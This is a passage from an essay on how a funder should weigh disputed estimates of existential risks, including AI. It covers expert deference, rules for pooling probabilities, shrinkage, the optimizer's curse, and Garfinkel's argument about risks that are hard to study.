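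That last number assumes that all hundred experts judged the argument independently. If ten of them read it and the other ninety each copied one of the ten, she has learned only what ten experts think and should stay at 31%. If none of them studied the argument, their rejection is barely evidence.

The experts must also be able to recognise a good argument when they see one. Some scientists give almost no weight to abstract arguments without data. They would reject this one whether or not it was sound, so the funder learns little from them. (They may still be right to distrust such arguments, but that needs a separate defence.)

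In an online debate about AI, a self-described layperson compared it with climate change. Within about 15 years of the Charney report, an influential American assessment from 1979, most climate experts agreed that there was a serious problem. The layperson took the continuing dispute about AI as a sign of weaker evidence. Somebody replied that in 1979 the industrial revolution was already more than a century old, and that climate researchers could point to trends in data, while people worried about extinction from AI had no comparable graph. This partly answers the layperson, since the study of AI risk may be at an earlier stage. But the person replying also conceded that the evidence about AI is weaker, which is what the layperson had inferred from the dissent.

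Dependence between experts can just as easily exaggerate agreement that a risk is large. People may join a community because they already share its unusual beliefs, rather than come to agree by studying the question together. *Ingroup deference* discusses how far members of the effective altruism community should trust one another. It concludes that if you learn the community's beliefs on a question were unusual from the beginning, you should move towards what people outside it think. Lewis applies a similar discount to philosophers of religion, many of whom are believers.

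Deference can also cause the same opinion to be counted more than once. Suppose Beatrice, who started at 40%, moves to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie then arrives at 40% on his own and averages all three figures. He gets 60%, although the three independent opinions average 53%, because Adam's view counts both directly and through Beatrice's. Lewis therefore wants people to keep two numbers, one based on their own judgment alone and one that takes other people's views into account. They should usually publish the first and act on the second. A funder who surveys experts should also ask for the first, or she may count a few influential people many times.

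### Two ways to combine probabilities

To turn a set of opinions into a budget, the funder needs a *pooling rule*, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The simplest is the average:

$$p_{\text{average}} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{n}.$$

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. First convert each probability to odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$. Then multiply the odds together, take the $n$th root, and convert back:

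$$o = \left(o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_{\text{geometric}} = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The simple average of the two estimates is about 1.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.1%. A funder would probably make similar decisions with either average.

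Now suppose one expert says 12% and another says one in a million.

| The two estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 12% and 1 in 1,000,000 | 6% | 0.04% |

The results now differ by a factor of about 160. If we count only people alive today, the average implies an expected loss of 480 million lives and the geometric mean about 3 million. The funder has used the same two opinions each time, so when experts disagree this widely, the estimate depends heavily on the rule for combining their opinions.

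The average suits cases where one expert is right and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 10% and 1%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is 5.5%. The geometric rule gives 3.2%, and anyone who bet at those odds would lose money on average.

Ord, who often favours averaging, gives a more dramatic example in which two surveyors inspect your holiday flat. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other says 0.00000000001%. The geometric rule puts the chance at about one in three million, so you would stay. The average puts it at 25%, so you would leave, which seems wiser. Some readers replied that two competent surveyors would never disagree this much, so one must have made a mistake. Ord answered that scientists really do report figures like the second surveyor's, because they give the tiny number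 they calculated without allowing for the chance that their model is wrong. Under the geometric rule, one such mistake can reduce the combined estimate of a serious danger to almost zero.

Averaging probabilities hardly distinguishes between small ones. Suppose an outsider says 10%, and an insider with much better information says 1 in 1,000. The average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider said 1 in 10,000. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second, so the result reflects how sure the insider is.

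The geometric rule also handles new evidence more consistently than averaging does. Suppose two experts start at 50% and 10%, or odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, and a discovery then multiplies both experts' odds by nine, moving them to 90% and 50%. The geometric rule gives 75% whether you pool their opinions before or after the update. Averaging gives 79% if you pool before the update and 70% if you pool after it. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a further problem with averaging. Ideally, a funder could treat the experts' probabilities as data and update on them using Bayes' theorem. But when everyone starts from a common prior, no weighted average that gives each expert some weight can reproduce the result of that update, except in trivial cases.

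Tests of actual forecasts favour the geometric rule too. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) combined the predictions of 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat the average. It also did better in an analysis of 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, though the gap was small, with a mean squared error of 0.116 against 0.122 for the average. The Metaculus data included no forecasts below 1%, so they don't show which rule works better when a forecaster gives a probability of one in a million.

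There are also cases where neither rule works. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each draw one card at random from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Alice and Bob look only at their own cards, and each says that Carol has a 50% chance of winning. Both rules then give 50%, but Carol is certain to win, because Alice or Bob would have said 0% if either had the king.

Something similar could happen with existential risks. Suppose two experts each start with an estimate of 0.1%, find separate evidence that makes the risk look ten times as likely, and report 1%. Both rules give 1%, but someone who combined their evidence would arrive at about 9%. If the experts had instead started at 10% and each found separate evidence that lowered their estimate to 1%, combining the evidence would give about 0.1%. The funder needs to know the experts' starting estimates and what evidence they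 share, as well as their final estimates.

Averaging seems the better default for disputes about speculative risks. Experts on AI often disagree about which basic picture of the technology is right, so their estimates are more like rival models than readings from the same instrument. A probability as low as one in a million also requires very strong evidence, which people who give such numbers for untested risks rarely have. The geometric rule is more attractive when the sceptic can show why the probability should be that low, or when all the experts have already allowed for the chance that their opponents are right.

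### What a credible minority can justify

Suppose ten equally credible experts assess a risk. One says 20%, and the other nine say one in a million. A funder who goes with the majority or the median uses one in a million and probably spends nothing. A funder who averages the estimates gets 2%, an expected loss of 160 million lives. The funder in the previous section also reached 2%, by giving an argument for a 20% risk a 1-in-10 chance of being sound. Here the share of experts who accept the argument plays the same role as her confidence in it.

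A funder can defer to experts without waiting for them to agree. If a tenth of them see a large danger, the funder can think that tenth is probably wrong and still spend a lot on reducing the danger. Lewis suggests something similar for mavericks with good records, whom he compares to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses are right more often than chance but less than half the time. When one of them attacks a consensus, Lewis thinks you should lose some confidence in the consensus without adopting the maverick's view, and that the question may be worth investigating further.

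The argument depends on how the opinions are averaged. With the geometric rule, the same ten opinions give a probability of about 1 in 290,000, or roughly 28,000 expected deaths. The argument also doesn't show that there is anything useful to spend money on, because the minority's 20% is an estimate of $p$, not $f$. The experts who take a danger seriously have probably thought most about preventing it, but they may also be too optimistic about their own projects.

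Beckstead would allow a few bets on ideas that elite common sense rejects, when the possible gain is large, the possible loss is small, and you will find out reasonably soon whether you were right. Work on existential risk can meet the first two conditions. It usually fails the third, because a century without a catastrophe is likely even if the risk is 2%, so it would do little to show who was right.

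### Keeping out fringe claims

If one credible dissenter in ten can justify a large budget, one crank in a thousand may seem to justify a smaller one. Among a thousand people, one who is certain that a disaster is coming adds 0.1 percentage points to the group's average estimate of its probability. If the disaster is human extinction, that amounts to an expected loss of 8 million lives, and many cranks predict other disasters.

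Beckstead suspects that straight averages give cranks too much weight, and he suggests dropping outliers or counting them for less. But this also discounts everyone else with an unusual view. In the panel of ten, dropping the highest and lowest estimates lowers the estimated risk from 2% to one in a million. A funder who wants to hear from credible minorities has to decide who is credible before looking at their answers.

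Lewis's probabilities for some disputed claims suggest how to give weight to expert opinion. He gives 10% to libertarian free will, the view that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism, because a substantial minority of philosophers and other intelligent people accept it. He gives cold fusion 1 in 100,000. Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and he thinks the community that still works on it looks like a renegade group with lower standards. He gives extrasensory perception (ESP) 1 in a million, citing near-universal scepticism among scientists and the bad predictive record of ESP researchers.

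Lewis's figures depend mostly on his judgements about who is reliable and who reached their view independently, so they aren't simple averages. If even one scientist in a thousand thought ESP was as likely as not, and the rest gave it no chance, the simple average would be 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times Lewis's number. He admits that judging reliability and independence can come close to assessing the claim itself, which modesty was meant to avoid.

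A funder can still check, without settling the dispute, whether the believers have done good work that their opponents respect, whether they come from different fields and traditions, and whether outsiders who examine the claim tend to move towards it. The worry about AI does well on the first test, since Hinton and Bengio share it. It does less well on independence, because many specialists entered the field already worried. If the funder halves the weight of the one worried expert on the panel of ten for this reason, the average falls from 2% to about 1%, whereas switching to the geometric rule would cut the 2% by a factor of several thousand.

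She should be more careful about ruling out claims because they sound odd. One of Lewis's readers objected that scientists dismiss ESP without looking because the subject is taboo, and that few sceptics have researched it. That objection is weak for ESP, because its researchers have a poor record. But a new danger can also sound ridiculous before qualified people have studied it, and their dismissal at that stage gives her little reason to rule it out.

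## The case for discounting estimates that have not been tested

The third answer is to trust an estimate less when nobody has tested it. A funder who takes this view starts with what she expected before she heard the estimate, and the less reliable the estimate is, the less she changes her mind. The idea is most familiar from charity evaluation, where promising figures often shrink once somebody checks them.

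### Hurford's doubts about unproven causes

In 2013 Peter Hurford, a writer and donor in the effective altruism community, announced that he would go back to giving to charities backed by strong evidence. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, he accepted that people can influence the far future, but not that they can do it reliably. Donors who fund work on existential risk have to rely on common sense and rough calculations of cost-effectiveness. Hurford thought such calculations have a bad record, play into common biases and don't fit how people ideally make decisions. He made an exception for donations that would teach him something about what works.

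One reader of *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* asked how bias could have made these causes too popular when almost nobody was funding them. That was a fair reply in 2013, but it has become weaker. Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast episode, report that Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the effective altruism community, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022. (The increase doesn't show that bias caused it.)

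Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, no longer seems to hold the view in this form. He works mainly on AI policy, which he would once have considered a speculative cause.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned a similar worry into a formula. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is clearly the better bet, but someone who goes by the averages alone would pick the new one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, avoids this mistake by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score

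$$\frac{3 \times 5 + 10 \times 3.66}{13} \approx 3.97,$$

while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

Karnofsky thinks donors often make the restaurant mistake. One of his examples is treating children for intestinal worms, which cost about $3.40 per year of healthy life according to a standard reference work. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, argued that one deworming charity would still look excellent if the quarter of its budget that went on other things was wasted, since the cost would only rise to $4.60. His adjustment allowed for wasted money but not for errors in the estimate itself. A few weeks after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported several errors in the spreadsheet behind the estimate, and the corrected cost was about $326, nearly 100 times the original figure.

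By 2016, Karnofsky had come to see AI as one of the most important risks, and he joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. This is consistent with his formula, which gives an estimate more weight as the evidence for it improves.

### How far to move a noisy estimate

Statisticians use the term *shrinkage* for moving a noisy estimate towards the prior, and further the noisier it is. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Start with a prior for the true value $\theta$ that is a bell curve with centre $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The estimate $x$ is the true value plus an error, which follows another bell curve with centre zero and standard deviation $e$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each possible $\theta$ after seeing the estimate is proportional to

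$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2s^2}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2e^2}\right).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives a new bell curve with

$$\text{centre} = m + w(x-m), \qquad \text{variance} = we^2, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is the fraction of the distance from the prior to the estimate that the funder should move. She should move halfway if the error is as large as the spread of the prior, and a fifth of the way if it is twice as large.

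An argument might imply a 10% chance of some catastrophe when the funder would have expected about 1 in 10,000. The "true" probability here is the one she would reach with unlimited time to study the question. Because the probabilities of disasters differ by many factors of ten, a logarithmic scale makes sense, with 1 in 10,000 at −4 and 10% at −1. Suppose the prior has a spread of 1 on this scale, which is a factor of ten. If the argument is typically wrong by a factor of about three (0.5 on the scale), then $w$ is 0.8 and the new centre is $-4 + 0.8 \times 3 = -1.6$, or about 2.5%. If the argument is typically wrong by a factor of 100 (2 on the scale), then $w$ is 0.2 and the new centre is −3.4, or about 0.04%.

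These centres are medians, meaning that the true probability is as likely to be higher as lower. The mean is larger:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times 10^{1.15 \times \text{variance}}.$$

| Typical error of the argument | Median | Mean | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 800 million |
| Half a factor of ten | 2.5% | 4.3% | 340 million |
| Two factors of ten | 0.04% | 0.33% | 27 million |
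| So large that the argument is useless | 0.01% | 0.14% | 11 million |

(A bell curve on this scale includes some impossible probabilities above 100%, but they hardly affect these figures.)

The mean falls less than the median because a noisier argument also leaves the funder less certain. When the error is two factors of ten, the range within one standard deviation of the median runs from 0.005% to 0.3%. The top of that range is 0.27 percentage points above the median and the bottom is 0.035 points below it, so the high values raise the mean more than the low values lower it.

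Spending should be based on the mean, because the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. If a risk has a 90% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being 3%, the median is zero, but the chance of catastrophe is 0.3%. A funder who used the median of 0.04% for the shaky argument would rank that risk below a well-measured risk of 0.1%, even though the mean for the shaky argument is more than three times as large as the well-measured risk.

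The discount is large, but the shaky argument still more than doubles the mean from the 0.14% that the prior implied. Karnofsky also gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of argument support it. If four independent arguments all lead to 10%, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 100, their average is typically wrong by only a factor of 10, and the mean rises to 1.2%. If all four rely on the same doubtful step, the funder gains much less from having four.

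### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even estimates that are right on average tend to be too high when they are picked for being the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem and recommend treating estimates of value as noisy and combining them with a prior. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2, as Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

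The estimate for the option you choose tends to be too high even when the options aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose you choose option A because it has the highest estimate, but B is really the best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. B's error averages zero, so A's average error can't be negative.

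The effect on a list of existential risks could be large. If ten risks were equally likely, and people's estimates of each were typically wrong by a factor of ten, the highest estimate would typically be about 35 times too high. The problem is smaller when risks differ in likelihood, as real ones do, because the largest is more likely to rank first on its merits. Smith and Winkler calculated that spacing three options one standard deviation apart reduces the disappointment (how far the top option falls short of its estimate) from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. They had first reported 0.22, but corrected it in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. The problem is also smaller when errors are shared, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which risk ranks first.

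The ranking is least reliable when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Someone who chooses the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

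Shrinkage can correct the ranking. Suppose charities' true effects are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. If a well-studied charity's estimate has a typical error of 50 lives, $w$ is 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. If a speculative charity's estimate has a typical error of 200 lives, $w$ is 0.2, and the same estimate shrinks to 50. The speculative charity would need an estimate four times as high to rank equally. But the discount also depends on how much the true effects vary. If the standard deviation of speculative charities' true effects is 400, $w$ is 0.8 again, and their estimates need no extra discount.

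The highest estimate in Ord's table is for AI, the risk he calls most speculative. The optimizer's curse could have put AI first even if it isn't the largest risk, but AI could also rank first because it is the largest. Ord may also have discounted his estimate already. In a comment under Karnofsky's GiveWell post, he said that Giving What We Can informally moved estimates towards a prior, and further when the evidence was weaker.

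### Thorstad on the value of the far future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised estimates of existential risk in several papers and on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He told Pierson and Gibert that he still doesn't think existential risk is very high or that the projects donors fund are particularly effective, so he doubts both $p$ and $f$. He thinks the effective altruism community moved from work with good evidence behind it, such as global health, to work with less evidence.

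Thorstad doesn't dismiss all of this work. He credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID, and he thinks preventing pandemics is worthwhile because one could kill millions of people. But some supporters claim it is the best use of money because it protects perhaps $10^{30}$ future beings. If that claim is wrong, he thinks preventing malaria might do more good.

Claims about future people depend on more untested numbers than the size of today's risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers a simple model in which every century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. Once humanity has survived this century, the expected value of that century and everything after it is

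$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \cdots = \frac{v}{r}.$$

A project that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by $fr$. Its expected value is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

In this model, the project's value does not depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20% per century, the project greatly improves humanity's chance of surviving this century, but humanity can then expect only about five more centuries. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the project improves that chance much less, but survival is worth much more. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of humanity's existence.

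To get a much larger value, people have to assume that the risk is high now but will fall steeply and stay low, which is called the *time of perils*. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, surviving this century would be worth a million centuries. Thorstad considers the time of perils one of the most speculative claims in the field. His calculation doesn't affect the argument for spending if a funder counts only the eight billion people now alive. But a funder who multiplies a disputed probability by the value of a vast future should discount her estimate of that value as well.

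### The choice of prior

All these discounts require a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where people are supposed to get one. BeerAdvocate at least knew the average score of its beers, but gave no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believes the site once used a higher number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when the site lowered that number.

Statisticians sometimes estimate the prior from the options themselves, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions two papers that applied it to this problem, one of them Smith and Winkler's. But the method works best with many comparable options. The risks in Ord's table have little in common, and nobody will ever learn the true probability of most of them.

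A funder could use a reference class instead, but Karnofsky admits that the choice is debatable. Should she compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with everything people do to help others? For AI, she could look at past predictions of doom, at new technologies in general, or at what happened when one species became much more capable than others. These would lead to very different priors. When the argument is typically wrong by two factors of ten, each factor of ten in the centre of the prior changes the answer about sixfold. (She could also start too high, for example by thinking it humble never to go below 1%.)

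The spread of the prior matters as well. David Barry, a reader of the GiveWell post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only the best 5% of similar charities would do so well. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the cost per life saved varied by a factor of ten across the middle 95% of them, and for about $4,500 if it varied by a factor of 10,000.

### What kind of mistake an argument makes

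Karnofsky's most surprising result is about *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. If the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. Karnofsky starts from a prior with centre 0 and spread 1, and he assumes that the error in a claimed value $X$ is as large as $X$ itself. The claim then shrinks to

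$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

A more extravagant threat should get less weight, so a threat of size 100 counts for about 0.01 and one of size 1,000 for about 0.001.

This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be $X/101$, which rises with $X$. One reader objected that the prior already makes extreme values unlikely, so there is no obvious reason to assume larger errors for them too. Ord thought a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was the wrong kind of prior for such cases.

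The same problem arises with the 10% argument. The calculation above assumes that the argument's figure is off by some random factor, but an argument can also be completely right or completely wrong. If the funder gives it a 1-in-10 chance of being sound and otherwise uses an estimate of 1 in 10,000, her overall estimate is about 1%, three times the mean of 0.33% from shrinkage. If the argument implied 50% instead of 10%, the all-or-nothing estimate would rise about fivefold, while the shrunken one would rise by only about 40%.

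The all-or-nothing picture seems to suit an argument about how a disaster would happen, because one false step can make the whole argument fail. Shrinkage suits a calculation that multiplies many rough numbers, like the one for deworming. Most estimates of speculative risks involve both kinds of mistake, so a funder might first ask whether the mechanism is real and then shrink the estimate of the risk's size.

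### Whether this differs from judging the arguments

This discount changes the probability, so someone who judges risks by the arguments can accept it. The funder counts her doubts twice only if she shrinks the estimate and then discounts it again for being speculative. Ord made a similar point to Karnofsky, who he thought had confused the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate it. Karnofsky's examples mostly show people calculating expected value badly.

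But Karnofsky also thinks that people can rarely put reasonable numbers on the prior and the error, and that intuition takes in much information that a formula leaves out. He concedes that relying on intuition can become an excuse for believing what you want, and that outsiders can check a formula. People who favour judging the arguments would take that as a reason to write down even rough numbers. GiveWell itself has sometimes done so. For example, it has multiplied the benefits found in its main deworming evidence by 0.13 because so much depended on one experiment.

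In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky considers adjusting a probability for every doubt and then acting on the result. He finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks a person should hesitate more when the reasoning behind an action is less certain, even if the final probability is the same. This conflicts with judging by the arguments, because a funder who has already included all her doubts in the probability needs some other reason for the extra hesitation.

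One possible reason to discount untested estimates is the effect on other people. Karnofsky points out that if donors took estimates at face value, charities would have a strong incentive to choose the programmes with the highest advertised value and then reveal little about how well they carried them out. A funder who insists on evidence encourages charities to collect and publish it. This is a good reason to reward testing where it is possible, but a weaker reason to avoid funding work on a risk that nobody can test yet, since no incentive can produce evidence that isn't available.

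### Research that was once unproven

Many successful projects were unproven when they began. One critic of Hurford's article asked whether effective altruists in Edward Jenner's day would have told him to stop working on smallpox, since nobody had made a vaccine before. By one count, the smallpox vaccine has saved more than half a billion lives.

People remember Jenner and forget the researchers whose ideas came to nothing, so his success doesn't show that unproven projects usually work. But such projects can save many lives on average even if they rarely work. If one in 10,000 saved as many lives as the smallpox vaccine and the rest did nothing, the average project would save 50,000 lives. History is therefore a reason for a funder to use a prior that allows for rare, enormous successes, but not a reason to believe any particular project's estimate.

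Jenner could also test his idea. In 1796 he gave a boy cowpox, exposed him to smallpox some weeks later, and saw that he stayed well. This would have counted as the kind of work Hurford later said he meant to favour, which gets quick feedback and proceeds by experiment. Hurford said he regretted writing about "unproven" causes instead.

A defender of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did mathematical research on AI safety, replied that mathematicians get quick feedback too. When Andrey Kolmogorov worked out the foundations of probability theory, he could check whether his axioms captured the properties he wanted, and Claude Shannon did something similar for information theory. The defender thought Hurford was using the wrong reference class, because people have a much better record of producing new mathematics than of deliberately changing society.

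This is a good argument that such research can produce theorems. But a funder also needs to know whether the theorems would make a catastrophe less likely, and she can't learn that by checking a proof. Hurford thought MIRI's work fitted his description in some ways but not in others, and a commenter suggested the work might get quick feedback without being experimental. Work on other risks can be easier to test in part. Researchers can test a vaccine platform or an air filter on ordinary diseases, even though they can't test it against a pandemic that would threaten everyone. A funder who shrinks untested estimates has a reason to prefer projects like these, because each partial test reduces the error in her estimate of $f$.

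## The case for spending more on risks that are poorly understood

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (May 2022), Ben Garfinkel notes that people concerned with existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Research often makes a frightening possibility look less frightening, but these dangers are hard to research. He therefore thinks the greater worry can be rational, even though people would probably worry less if they understood the dangers better.

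### How worry collects on what nobody can analyse

When people first hear about certain risks, they may reasonably think that each could be a huge threat to human survival. Garfinkel suggests a credence of around 10% at this stage that the risk is *major*, meaning that it would lead to an existential catastrophe by default. Anyone with that credence should also be about 90% confident that enough evidence would show the risk isn't major. So if researchers can study the risk, they will probably find that it isn't major, but if they can't, the credence stays at around 10%.

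Garfinkel tentatively lists six candidates for major risks: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion. Suppose each starts with an independent 10% chance of being major, and researchers can find out whether the risk is major for every candidate except AI and nanotechnology. There is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that the other four all turn out not to be major. AI and nanotechnology would then top the list, although nobody would have learned anything new about either.

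One reader took this as a claim about flawed human psychology. Garfinkel replied that he was describing how a rational person should update, and gave an example with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and you start out 90% sure that each one never pays. You can't see the payouts when you pull the lever. But the first machine has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer and ask which kind it is, while the second has no markings.

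Say that a pull costs 5 cents and a paying machine gives a dollar. Before the call, a pull on either machine is worth 10 cents on average. After the call, there is a 90% chance that you know the first machine is worthless, and the second is still worth 10 cents a pull. You should therefore play the second machine, even though it is probably worthless too. (If you learn that the first machine pays, you should play that one.)

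This may look irrational. If you expect to lower your credence after the call, why not lower it now? The answer is that your credence today has to equal the average of the credences you might hold later, and it does:

$$0.9 \times 0\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10\%.$$

The same is true when research is less reliable. If the manufacturer is right 90% of the time, there is an 82% chance that he says the machine doesn't pay, which lowers your credence to about 1.2%, and an 18% chance that he says it does, which raises it to 50%. The average is still 10%.

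Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election. The next news might raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, the forecaster must think the rise is twice as likely as the fall. The forecaster can therefore predict that the estimate will probably rise, but gains nothing by raising it early, because the fall would be larger.

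### An asteroid that astronomers could check

Something similar happened with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Astronomers initially put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 as high as 3.1% (Strickland 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Further observations ruled that out but left a 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon.

The estimated chance of a lunar impact was this high because astronomers didn't know the asteroid's path very precisely. Along the relevant axis, the positions that led to an impact covered about 2,600 kilometres, while the predicted position had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. Astronomers found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the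 standard deviation to 720 kilometres. The new prediction was 28 of these new standard deviations from the nearest position that would hit the Moon, so the chance fell to practically zero. If the new prediction had landed in the middle of the impact range, the chance would have risen to about 93%. NASA explained that the estimate changed because astronomers knew the asteroid's course better, not because the course had changed.

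2024 YR4 would not have been visible from the ground again until 2028. Without the Webb telescope, the estimated chance of impact would have stayed near 4% for two more years, whether or not the asteroid was going to hit. An asteroid this small can't end humanity, but Garfinkel's argument concerns risks that people have no comparable way to check. He accepts that better-informed people will probably look back on some of today's worries as excessive, as many now do with the overpopulation fears of the 1960s and 1970s.

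### What the slot machines leave out

One reader pointed out that if there were many machines, you would eventually find an identifiable one that paid, and you would play it and forget about the mysterious one. With forty identifiable machines, each with a 10% chance of paying, you would have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one that paid. Garfinkel agreed that his story works only if the list of serious candidates is short.

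The same reader also suggested that the pattern arises because people usually stop doing things that are definitely dangerous, so the remaining dangers are mostly unproven. That would explain why ambiguous risks stay on the list even if researchers often confirm the risks they study. But this explanation works only if society can't stop an activity until someone proves it dangerous, which the reader thought might be true of AI.

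The example also assumes that unmarked machines pay as often as marked ones, but they could pay less often or more often. Vague predictions of disaster are easy to make and hard to refute, so a list of hard-to-analyse risks may contain more false alarms than a list of precise ones. But new technologies are harder to analyse than asteroids and may also be more dangerous, because humanity has survived asteroids for a very long time. If half as many unmarked machines paid, the second machine's chance of paying would start at about 5% instead of 10%, but it would still be a better choice than a machine you knew was worthless.

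A larger gap, for a funder, is that pulling the lever on a paying machine always works. Garfinkel's argument concerns the probability $p$ and leaves out $f$, the fraction of the risk that more money would remove, which may be tiny when nobody knows how the disaster would unfold. (Garfinkel treats learning about a risk and working to reduce it as separate activities, so his argument doesn't rely on the value of information.)

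### Whether "maybe" justifies 10%

The 10% starting point drew the sharpest objection. One commenter agreed that poorly understood risks will tend to have larger estimates, but said that a great many things could provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat". The commenter expected to dismiss about 99% of them after further thought, and conservatively supposed that these would end at 1%. Even if the remaining 1% turned out to be certain to kill humanity, the starting credence should be no more than

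$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 2\%.$$

A second commenter thought this was ungenerous because small changes to the figures restore Garfinkel's result. If one risk in ten turns out to be certain doom and the other nine end up at 1%, the starting credence in each is about 11%.

Garfinkel replied that the 10% was somewhat arbitrary and that he meant it only for "the absolute most plausible category of risks". He thought most ideas about how humanity might end should start below 1%. So the two sides mostly disagree about which ideas they are counting. The first commenter had also said that 10% could be reasonable once you learn that many people who have thought hard about a risk are still worried.

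A starting point of 2% would weaken the argument but not defeat it. On the commenter's figures, a risk that nobody can study stays at 2%, and one that researchers study and dismiss falls to 1%, so the unstudied risk looks only twice as large. But research can lower some estimates much further. Ord's 2020 estimates for climate change and nuclear war were each 1 in 1,000, and an unstudied risk at 2% would still look twenty times as large as either.

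Another commenter thought 10% could be too low. They thought a 50% prior for existential catastrophe might be reasonable for a technology more powerful than humans, because that power is a reason to worry even without detailed evidence about what the technology would do. This is a better reason than pure ignorance, since it is based on a feature of AI that honeybee collapse lacks, but it doesn't justify choosing 50% over 5%. People have built plenty of machines that are stronger or faster than humans without losing control of the future, and the main dispute is whether greater intelligence is different.

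### When the safety argument might be wrong

Sometimes experts say they have shown that a risk is tiny. The chance that they have made a mistake can then be much larger than the risk they calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let $q$ be the chance that the experts' argument is flawed, $a$ the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $b$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. Then

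$$\text{chance of catastrophe} = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

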